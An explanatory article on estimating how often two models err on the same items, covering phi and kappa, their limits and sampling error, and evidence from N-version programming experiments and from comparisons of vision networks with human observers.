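# Estimating how often models make the same errors: paired outcomes, priors and the limits of one-off diversity measures

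## What error correlation is and how paired outcomes measure it

Error correlation is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same inputs. It matters when people combine models in the hope that one will make up for another's mistakes, as when a panel of language models votes on an answer or a second model checks the first. This hope rests on the old argument about crowds that if the members' errors are unbiased and independent, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Extra members help much less when their errors coincide.

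Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define error correlation for classification using an indicator that equals 1 when a model is wrong on an input and 0 when it is right. The error correlation between two models is the correlation between their indicators over the same inputs. Computing it requires graded items, meaning questions or test inputs on which someone has marked each model's answer right or wrong. Accuracy scores alone are not enough, because two models that are each right 80% of the time may share all their errors or none of them.

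### The table of joint outcomes

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 graded items and each gets 200 of them wrong. Every item falls into one of four joint outcomes:

| | Second model wrong | Second model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First model right | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two error rates, e₁ and e₂, are both 0.20 here, and the joint error rate j, the share of items on which both models are wrong, is 0.10. If the errors were independent, j would be e₁ × e₂ = 0.04, or 40 items. Both models are actually wrong on 100 items, which is 60 more and two and a half times as many. If someone uses the second model to check the first, it will be wrong on half of the first model's errors, rather than the fifth expected if errors were independent.

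The counts have to come from the same items, a precondition of the method Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use in *Beyond accuracy*. The models can see the items in any order, as long as their answers can be matched by item afterwards.

### Phi and kappa

The correlation between the two error indicators goes by the name phi:

φ = (j − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

The numerator is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected if the models erred independently. The denominator puts that difference on the scale of an ordinary correlation coefficient. For the table above, φ = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. When the two models have equal error rates, phi is the second model's error rate on items the first gets wrong minus its error rate on items the first gets right. Here those rates are 50% and 12.5%, a difference of 37.5 percentage points.

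Kappa starts from agreement instead. Cohen's kappa is a statistic from psychology for the agreement of two raters, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it to right/wrong outcomes in order to compare image-recognition networks with human observers. They named the result error consistency. Let a be the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c the share that independent models with the same error rates would reach:

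c = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

In the example a = 0.80 and c = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, so κ = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, the same as phi. The two match because the models have equal error rates, which makes the table symmetric. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, prove that kappa and phi are identical for any symmetric table. Otherwise kappa is the harmonic mean and phi the geometric mean of the same two quantities, so kappa is never larger than phi when the association is positive.

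In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as the probability that the second model copies the first model's outcome, assuming it otherwise errs independently at the same rate. In the example, copying on 37.5% of items produces joint errors on 0.375 × 0.20 = 0.075 of all items. Chance on the remaining items adds 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.025, which gives the example's joint error rate of 0.10.

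Statisticians disagree about which measure to prefer. Geirhos and colleagues leave out the correlation coefficient, citing earlier arguments that it measures agreement poorly. Delgado and Tibau object to kappa because, when used to grade classifiers against the truth, it can rate a worse classifier above a better one. Phi is more convenient for voting because the variance of an average depends on correlations, so phi leads directly to an effective number of votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 effective votes for nine language-model judges with an average pairwise phi of 0.391. The value of 0.375 in the example is therefore ordinary for real models.

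### Unequal error rates put a ceiling on phi

Now let the first model be wrong on 10% of items and the second on 40%. Even if every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one, 300 items in a thousand remain on which only the worse model fails. The joint error rate cannot exceed 0.10, and phi cannot exceed

(0.10 − 0.04) / √(0.09 × 0.24) ≈ 0.41.

In general, with e_S for the smaller error rate and e_L for the larger, *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) gives a bound that reduces to

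φ_max = √[e_S(1 − e_L) / (e_L(1 − e_S))].

Kappa has a lower maximum for the same pair, about 0.29. Phi also has a minimum, and *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a finance paper, contains a proof of it. For two models that are each wrong on 20% of items, the minimum is −0.25, which occurs when they are never wrong together.

Because of this ceiling, the same phi can describe different amounts of overlap. When two models both have 20% error rates, a phi of 0.375 means that half of each model's errors are shared. When the error rates are 10% and 40%, the same phi means that the weaker model also makes about 95% of the better model's errors. Ranking pairs by raw phi therefore tends to make pairs of unequal strength look more independent than they are.

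Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, discuss two remedies. One is to divide phi by its maximum, though they relay a warning against this when the two rates are far apart. The other, which they favour, is the odds ratio. In the example, the odds that the second model is wrong are 1 to 1 when the first is wrong and 1 to 7 when the first is right, a ratio of 7. Unequal error rates do not limit how large the odds ratio can be. At error rates of 10% and 40%, an odds ratio of 7 corresponds to a phi of only 0.27. Neither remedy makes it safe to omit the error rates, and the simplest precaution is to publish all four counts.

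### Why rare errors make every measure unstable

The information in all of these measures comes from the items that at least one model gets wrong, especially those that both get wrong. When two models have the same error rate e and their total numbers of errors stay fixed, each additional item that both get wrong raises phi by 1 / [n × e(1 − e)], where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and 20% errors, that increase is 0.006. With 100 items and 2% errors, each model has two errors and phi can only be −0.02, 0.49 or 1, so a single item can change the estimate from near-independence to a substantial correlation.

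The measures stop being informative when a model makes no errors. If neither model errs, kappa is undefined. If only one model errs, kappa is zero however many errors it makes, as Klein and colleagues prove, and phi becomes zero divided by zero. When models are very accurate, a small sample often contains errors from only one of them by chance, which makes kappa estimates too low on average. This is why Geirhos and colleagues ask for items on which performance is neither perfect nor at chance level.

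Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one outcome is rare, and a single case can then change it substantially. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged each dog fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but only one of those agreements was on an unfit dog, and kappa was 0.18. The paper also reports that splitting the 53 agreements 27 to 26, with the seven disagreements unchanged, raises kappa to 0.77. In the original data, if both examiners had passed the one dog that both failed, kappa would have been about −0.03. If the first examiner had also failed one of the six dogs that only the second failed, it would have been about 0.35.

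### The sampling error of phi

A different draw of 1,000 items from the same source would give somewhat different counts and a different phi. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) works out how much phi would vary between draws. Machine-learning researchers call phi the Matthews coefficient when they use it to compare a classifier's predictions with the true labels. The same mathematics applies when two models' outcomes replace the predictions and labels.

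Their method is the delta method, which approximates phi by a straight line near the observed table. Each of the four shares p has a slope g, the rate at which phi changes as that share changes. For the example the slopes are 2.50 for both wrong, −1.80 for each of the two outcomes with a single error, and 0.16 for neither wrong. The large-sample variance of phi is the variance of these slopes over the items, divided by n. The average slope is zero here, so only the squares remain:

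(0.1 × 2.50² + 0.2 × 1.80² + 0.7 × 0.16²) / n ≈ 1.288 / n

The standard error is the square root, about 1.13/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

| Graded items | Approximate 95% interval around φ = 0.375 |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 0.31 |
| 200 | ± 0.16 |
| 500 | ± 0.10 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.07 |
| 2,000 | ± 0.05 |

Fifty items are barely enough to distinguish this pair from an independent one. A thousand are easily enough for that, but too few to tell whether a pair at 0.375 differs from a pair at 0.42. The constant 1.13 applies only to this table. If both error rates fell to 2% while phi stayed at 0.375, the same calculation would give about 3.13/√n, and the same precision would require between seven and eight times as many items.

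With few items, intervals from the straight-line approximation contain the true value somewhat less often than they should. Itaya and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several settings. With 50 items, a class that made up 10% of them and a true coefficient of 0.4, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 91.5% of the time. This rose to 93.7% when they first applied Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1. For the example with 50 items, the transformed interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.64.

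The textbook formula for correlations, which sets the variance on Fisher's scale to 1/(n − 3), does worse, and more data does not fix the problem. It assumes normally distributed variables, which right/wrong indicators are not. In the same setting, its coverage was still only 88.7% at 10,000 items, and it was about 58% with a true coefficient of 0.8. The bootstrap, which resamples the items, is a common alternative to formulas. Where graded items are scarce, the estimate can rely partly on a prior that is updated as outcomes arrive.

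All these intervals assume that the items are independent draws, but benchmarks often contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage. In the simulations of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), standard errors for a model's mean score averaged about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large when they accounted for clusters as when they ignored them. The same problem will usually affect phi, because if a passage is too hard for both models, ten questions about it don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

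### Coincidence, shared difficulty and identical wrong answers

Phi measures how often two models' errors coincide, relative to chance. It does not show that the models give the same wrong answers, or that they resemble each other beyond finding the same items hard, though people often infer both.

The example table could arise from copying, as in the account by Klein and colleagues, or from two models that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 items are so easy that neither model ever misses one, and each model independently has a 50% chance of failing each of the other 400. On average, both will be wrong on 100 items, only the first on 100, only the second on 100, and neither on 700. This is the same table, with the same phi of 0.375, but here shared difficulty accounts for all of the correlation. The residual correlation, which is what remains after adjusting for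 shared difficulty, is therefore zero. In the copying account, where every item is equally hard, the residual correlation is 0.375.

The four counts alone are not enough to tell which of these stories is true. Removing the 600 easy items would settle it, because in the second story phi would drop to zero even though neither model has changed. Phi therefore describes a pair of models on a particular set of items, and its value may differ on a benchmark with a different mix of easy and hard questions.

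Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found both parts of this pattern in real data. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured each answer's error in orders of magnitude, so their correlations reflect the size and direction of errors and are not values of phi. After they subtracted the average error on each item within a run, the errors of repeated samples from one model were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Across items, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591.

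The figure for different models is the closer analogue of shared difficulty, because repeated samples from one model also share errors specific to that model. Overlap limits the benefit of averaging answers largely regardless of its source. Averaging thirty samples reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single sample, whereas samples that were unbiased and independent on each item would have reduced it by 74–79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not name a cause. Similar training text, the way the questions were built and mistakes in the answer key would all make models err together. Their audit flagged 5.5% of items as possible key errors, but removing these changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so a faulty key is unlikely to be the main explanation.

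Phi treats an answer only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the agree-when-wrong rate, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate expected by chance depends on the question format. With four options, three of them wrong, two models that picked among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time. On one collection of such questions, the average pair matched about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues count only joint errors because overall agreement also reflects accuracy, and two good models agree on most questions because both are right.

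In the example, a rate of 60% would mean that the two models gave matching answers in 60 of the 100 joint errors and different answers in the other 40. Someone who accepts an answer only when the models agree would then accept 60 errors per thousand items and catch the other 40. At a rate of 100%, they would accept all 100. Phi would be 0.375 in both cases. The rate can also be 100% when the models' errors are independent, as on yes/no questions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

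### Single-snapshot proxies

Graded joint outcomes take a lot of work to collect. Someone has to write or check an answer key, open-ended tasks may not have one, and the precision table above shows that hundreds of items are needed even in a favourable case. People therefore often use a single-snapshot proxy instead. This is one measurement of how different two models are, such as the share of items on which their outputs differ, a distance between their answers or a diversity score. Many such measurements need no grading and can be made before the models go into use. It also seems reasonable that models which behave differently will fail differently.

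The share of items on which exactly one of two models is wrong, d, does not determine how correlated their errors are. It equals e₁ + e₂ − 2j, where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates and j is their joint error rate. In the example, d is 20% and phi is 0.375. But d is also 20% for two models that are each wrong on 10% of items and never together (phi = −0.11), and for two that are each wrong on half the items and jointly on 40% (phi = 0.60). In *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, phi and simple matching, which is one minus d, correlated at only 0.47 when both base rates were 10%. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate j as (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2, but finding those rates requires graded answers. Comparing raw outputs inflates d because it also counts items on which both models are wrong in different ways.

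## Twenty-seven programs for one specification: testing whether failures are independent

Engineers were counting joint failures well before language models existed. In N-version programming, different people or teams write separate versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method should help most if the versions fail independently, and in the early 1980s its analysts generally assumed that they would. Some engineers proposed testing critical software by running two versions against each other and trusting any output on which they agreed. Two-version software already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

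### The experiment

The programmers were 27 graduate and senior undergraduate students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirements for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar points against fifteen conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. They received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random test inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

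All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program produced 241 true/false results, and it failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

To find out how many joint failures independence would produce, Knight and Leveson started from each version's own failure rate, pᵢ. The chance that no version fails on an input, P₀, is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over versions of the chance that this version fails and the other 26 do not. What remains is the chance that two or more fail:

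P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If K is the number of inputs out of n on which two or more versions fail, then under independence

z = (K − nP_more) / √[nP_more(1 − P_more)]

follows approximately a standard normal distribution, and a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. K was 1,255 and z was 100.51, which implies an expected count of only about 126. Two of the inputs defeated eight versions at once. A shared campus did not explain the result, since all the common faults identified in a preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

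### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, rejected the experiment as a test of the method, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that it measured casual programming by students who had followed no prescribed development process. In their view, 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software, and a six-page specification left little room for diversity. A UCLA study with six versions in six languages and a 64-page specification had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its programmers removed before acceptance.

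Knight and Leveson answered these points in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA study, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been deliberately difficult. The 200 inputs were used to screen programs that the students had already tested. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would make the programs more alike. The UCLA programmers were also students.

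Their answer about identical faults matters most for measuring error correlation. A count of identical faults does not show how often two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. For the Knight–Leveson programs, comparing faults would have been a poor substitute for running the programs on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Many joint failures came instead from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

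Joseph also objected that a vote produces a wrong output only when a majority gives the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority still fails to deliver an output, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave identical figures. The objection does not affect the test of independence, which concerns only whether failures coincide.

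The critics' main claim was that a more disciplined process would have removed the dependence, but nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to test it. The nearest evidence came from a NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities, which used a development method close to UCLA's (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Its results on 921,000 inputs also led to the rejection of independence. The co-authors included both Knight and his critic Kelly.

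Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the original experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the 1980s specification to agents running 23 different models and requested programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 configurations, 48 yielded a program that passed the 200-input screen. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against 115 expected under independence (z = 29.2). That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but chance is no more plausible as an explanation. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults in their programs came from ambiguity.

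### Why separately written programs fail together

On either account, some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program. Consistent with this, the students gave very similar answers in their questionnaires about which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such variation is enough to make failures coincide, even if the programmers have no contact with or influence on one another.

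Their model imagines the population of all programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of this population that fails on x. Now draw two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

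joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate under independence. The second cannot be negative and is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Programs can therefore fail often and still be independent, provided that every input is equally hard, while programs that rarely fail can be strongly dependent. With μ for the mean of θ, the correlation is

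φ = (variance of θ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

Suppose that 90% of inputs are fairly easy and 10% are very hard:

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One program fails (θ) | Two programs both fail (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| All | 100% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.18² = 3.2%, but it is actually 9%. The difference, 0.0576, is the variance of θ, and dividing it by 0.18 × 0.82 gives a phi of about 0.39. This correlation comes entirely from shared difficulty. Half of all failures occur on the hard inputs, so when one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, and the chance that the second program fails rises from 18% to 50%.

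Shared difficulty also limits what voting can achieve. A majority of three such programs fails on 12.2% of inputs, and a majority of five on 10.7%. Adding more programs never brings the rate below 10%, because most programs fail on the hard inputs and outvote the rest. If failures were independent at the same 18% rate, a majority of three would fail on 8.6% of inputs, and the rate would approach zero as programs were added.

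The effect can be large even when no input is this hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population with an average failure rate of 0.02%, in which no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in θ, it takes seventeen.

Knight and Leveson's published counts can be split in the same way. On average across all 351 pairs of versions, both versions failed on about 13 inputs per million. The square of the mean failure rate accounts for 0.5 of these, which leaves 12.5 for the variance of θ. The corresponding phi is 0.018, although joint failures were 26 times as common as the squared mean implies. When failures are this rare, phi can look negligible even when the predicted joint rate has a large error.

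This calculation does not prove that difficulty caused the excess of joint failures. Any such excess, averaged over pairs, can be expressed as variance in θ, whether the programmers found the same geometry hard or learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Both count as difficulty in the model because θ depends on who writes the programs as well as on the input. The same ambiguity affects language models, where adjusting for difficulty requires deciding which models to define it by.

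### Different methods, different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population, which is why their model never gives a correlation below zero. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own population of programs and its own difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). For one program from each:

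joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. In the example above, suppose that each method still has a hard tenth of the inputs, but not necessarily the same tenth:

| Inputs that are hard under both methods | Joint failure rate | φ |
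|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same tenth) | 9.0% | 0.39 |
| 5% | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 3.2% | 0 |
| None | 2.6% | −0.04 |

Most of the gain here comes from reducing a large overlap in failures. Reducing the overlap below the level expected under independence adds little, because at that level each program already fails on few of the inputs that are hard for the other.

Negative correlation is possible in practice but hard to rely on. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, a case it calls rather contrived. It also warns that two-out-of-three voting can do worse with three methods than with one, even when the methods have equal average failure rates.

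Evidence from AI-written code supports the weaker claim that using different sources reduces the overlap in failures without removing it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority votes of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, this fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style.

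### What the experiment shows about a particular pair

The z of 100.51 rejects independence for the 27 versions as a group, and a minority of strongly related versions could have produced it. A pair needs its own comparison of actual with expected joint failures, which Nogueira and colleagues make for their programs. Knight and Leveson published the joint failures of every Virginia version with every Irvine version, so the same calculation is possible for theirs:

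| Versions (Virginia, Irvine) | Failures of each | Joint failures | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11.1 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 24 | 323 and 260 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Version 20 would have added nothing as a backup for version 8, because it failed on every input that made version 8 fail. Version 24 would have covered all of version 8's failures, since none of the million inputs made both versions fail. Both backups came from the other university, and an engineer who knew only the average over all pairs would have had no reason to prefer either one. The first two pairs in the table also have the highest phi that their unequal failure rates allow.

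Of the 162 Virginia–Irvine pairs, 72 include at least one version that never failed, so phi is undefined for them. Another 54 had no joint failures. That is weak evidence of negative correlation when independence would produce far less than one joint failure in a million inputs, as for versions 8 and 24. Eckhardt and Lee similarly note that a pair may not reflect its population, since two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs even if θ is constant, just as a fair coin may come up heads twice in a row.

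Average failure rates hide a similar spread in the benefit of voting. In the Knight–Leveson data, the mean fell from about 700 failures per million for single versions to about 40 for majority votes among three versions, whereas independent failures would have given about one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some three-version systems were still considerably less reliable than some single versions. Among the programs that Ron and colleagues collected from coding agents, the mean fell from 387 to 131 failures per million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The remaining trios must have averaged about 416 failures per million, slightly more than the average single program.

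Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a spectrum of possibilities for a pair of programs, from entirely separate failures to identical ones, with independence as a single point in between. How the programs were developed may make some parts of the spectrum more plausible, but it does not determine where the pair falls. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) explain in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* that there is also no simple way to put an upper bound on the correlation. They recommend evaluating the two-version system as a whole by combining a prior with the results of tests on that pair.

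## Vision models and human observers: how wide the intervals are

Knight and Leveson could run their programs on a million inputs. When one member of a pair is a person, every graded item takes up someone's time, so a study may have only a few hundred items. Researchers who compare image-recognition networks with people have worked with samples of this size since 2020, and for several years they usually published kappas without any measure of precision.

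### Comparing errors image by image

Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency because accuracy was no longer informative. Networks already matched people's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they might have been using a quite different strategy. The psychologist David Green had argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli as well as overall scores. Two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so a kappa near zero is evidence that their strategies differ.

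The human data came from ten people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the cue conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, did no better, at 0.066.

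The networks agreed much more with one another. Kappa was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. The highest value for any pair was 0.793, between two networks that differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining such networks might help less than people hoped.

The paper mainly reports two kinds of uncertainty: the range of kappas that independent observers would produce by chance, which is enough to tell whether a measured value differs from zero, and intervals for the averages of groups of pairs. Neither shows how far the 0.793 might be from the true value for that pair. With 160 line drawings, the large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.68 to 0.91. Even that is probably too favourable, because 0.793 was the largest of 120 estimates, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

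Differences in accuracy also affected the comparison with people. ResNet-50 chose the correct shape on 18% of the cue conflict images, while people averaged 78%. With that gap, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12, even if the network had been right only on images that the person also got right. The measured 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. On silhouettes, where the accuracies were 54% and 75%, the maximum was about 0.55. Human observers are closer to one another in accuracy, so the kappas between them can be higher.

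### The bootstrap for paired outcomes

In 2021 Geirhos and another group of co-authors turned this method into a benchmark, model-vs-human. It compares 52 networks with people on images altered in 17 ways, for instance by adding noise or lowering the contrast. Most of these corruptions come in several strengths, and each strength is a separate condition with 160 to 640 images and typically four to six human observers. Klein and colleagues later went back to these data and calculated intervals with the bootstrap. For one person and one model, it works as follows:

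1. List the images, each with its pair of outcomes, such as "person wrong, model right".
2. Draw as many images as the list contains, at random and with replacement. Some images will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each image keeps its pair of outcomes.
3. Calculate kappa for the new list, including the error rates and the agreement expected by chance.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

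Resampling must keep the person's and the model's outcomes for each image together. If the two sets were resampled separately, the paired outcomes would no longer refer to the same image, and the kappas would scatter around zero.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, there were 100 joint errors and 100 errors by each model alone, which gave a kappa of 0.375. One resample might contain 92 joint errors, 108 by the first model alone and 97 by the second alone, which gives a kappa of 0.35. Over thousands of resamples, the interval should be close to the ±0.07 from the large-sample formula.

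The bootstrap is most useful for scores whose intervals have no convenient formula. A network's overall score in model-vs-human is averaged over the human observers in a condition, then over the conditions of a corruption, then over the 17 corruptions. Klein and colleagues repeated this whole calculation for every resample, so their intervals apply to the published score itself.

### Which published differences survived

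The main conclusion of the 2021 benchmark held up. People are more consistent with one another than any of the 52 networks is with people, and sampling error does not explain the gap. The accuracy mismatch may still explain part of the gap, because resampling images does not remove the mismatch.

The order of the networks was much less certain. The highest-scoring one was a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues also compared the original ranking with the ranking in each of 10,000 resamples, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.88, which means that the rankings agreed on 94% of pairs (the paper gives 88%) and that a typical resample reversed about 80 of the 1,326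 pairs of networks. The ranking is therefore fairly stable overall, but it doesn't reliably order networks with similar scores.

Overlapping intervals do not show that two networks are equally similar to people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that all models in such a study are tested on the same images, which makes separate intervals too cautious for comparing two of them. A better method is to calculate the difference between the two models' kappas in each resample and take the percentiles of those differences. This might resolve some of the differences that looked unresolved in the reanalysis.

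Estimates for single conditions are much less precise than the overall averages. For a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval from 400 trials is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. That width applies to observers of moderate accuracy. The large-sample formula gives a width of 0.20 when both observers are right on 75% of images, 0.28 at 90% and 0.39 at 95%.

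The downward bias of kappa near perfect accuracy can be large. Suppose two observers are each right 98% of the time, their true kappa is 0.5, and they see 50 images. In about 29% of such experiments, exactly one of them makes no errors, so kappa is zero. In another 22%, neither makes an error, and kappa is undefined. The same happens near zero accuracy, when one observer gets nothing right. Resampling makes the problem worse, because a resample of a list with only two or three errors will often include none of them.

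### Kappa as a probability of copying

The reading of kappa as a probability of copying assumes equal error rates, and Klein and colleagues extended it to unequal ones. If e₁ is the error rate of the observer being copied, e₂ that of the copier and p the probability of copying, then

κ = p × f, where f = 2e₁(1 − e₁) / [e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)]

The factor f is 1 when the error rates are equal. Suppose a person is wrong on 20% of images, a model is wrong on 40%, and kappa is 0.30. If the model is the copier, f is 0.73 and the probability of copying is 0.41. If the person is the copier, f is 1.09 and the probability is 0.28. The estimate from the same table therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of who copies whom.

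The factor f is also 1 whenever the copied observer is wrong on exactly half of the items, whatever the other's error rate. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people get right about half the time, so that kappa has the same meaning for strong and weak models. In practice, they compromise and advise aiming for about 75% accuracy and staying below 90%, partly because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard. When people are 75% accurate, f is 0.75 for a model that is right half the time and 1.25 for one that is right 90% of the time.

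Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, includes error consistency with the same human observers, but nobody had stored the networks' outcomes for each image. Klein and colleagues therefore used the copying model to simulate outcomes that matched the published kappas, assuming accuracies at the midpoint of the mathematically possible range. A CLIP network again came first, but the intervals for the other networks were so wide that any of those in the top ten could have been second.

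### Choosing the number of images

The copying model is mainly useful for planning, before there are any outcomes to resample. For example, a researcher might want to compare a model with one person, expect the model to be right on 85% of images and the person on 75%, and guess that kappa will be about 0.4.

With the person as the copied observer, e₁ = 0.25 and e₂ = 0.15, so f is 1.15 and the probability of copying is 0.4 / 1.15 = 0.347. Some of the model's errors will be copies. To reach 15% overall, its error rate on the remaining images has to be

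(0.15 − 0.347 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.347) ≈ 0.097

A researcher can now choose the number of images, n, by simulating the experiment. For each image, the simulation makes the person wrong with probability 0.25. It then gives the model the same outcome as the person with probability 0.347, and otherwise makes the model wrong with probability 0.097. After n images, it calculates kappa. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much kappa varies at that n, and the researcher increases n until the spread is small enough.

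For a few hundred images or more, the large-sample formula gives nearly the same answer as a simulation. The expected table has 10.25% joint errors, 14.75% errors by the person alone and 4.75% by the model alone, giving a standard error of about 1.08/√n.

| Images | Approximate 95% interval around κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 160 | ± 0.17 |
| 400 | ± 0.11 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.07 |
| 1,800 | ± 0.05 |

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer as a rule of thumb. Here that is enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.3 but not from 0.35. Adding human observers also helps, but less than one might expect from the number of extra trials, because people tend to find the same images hard.

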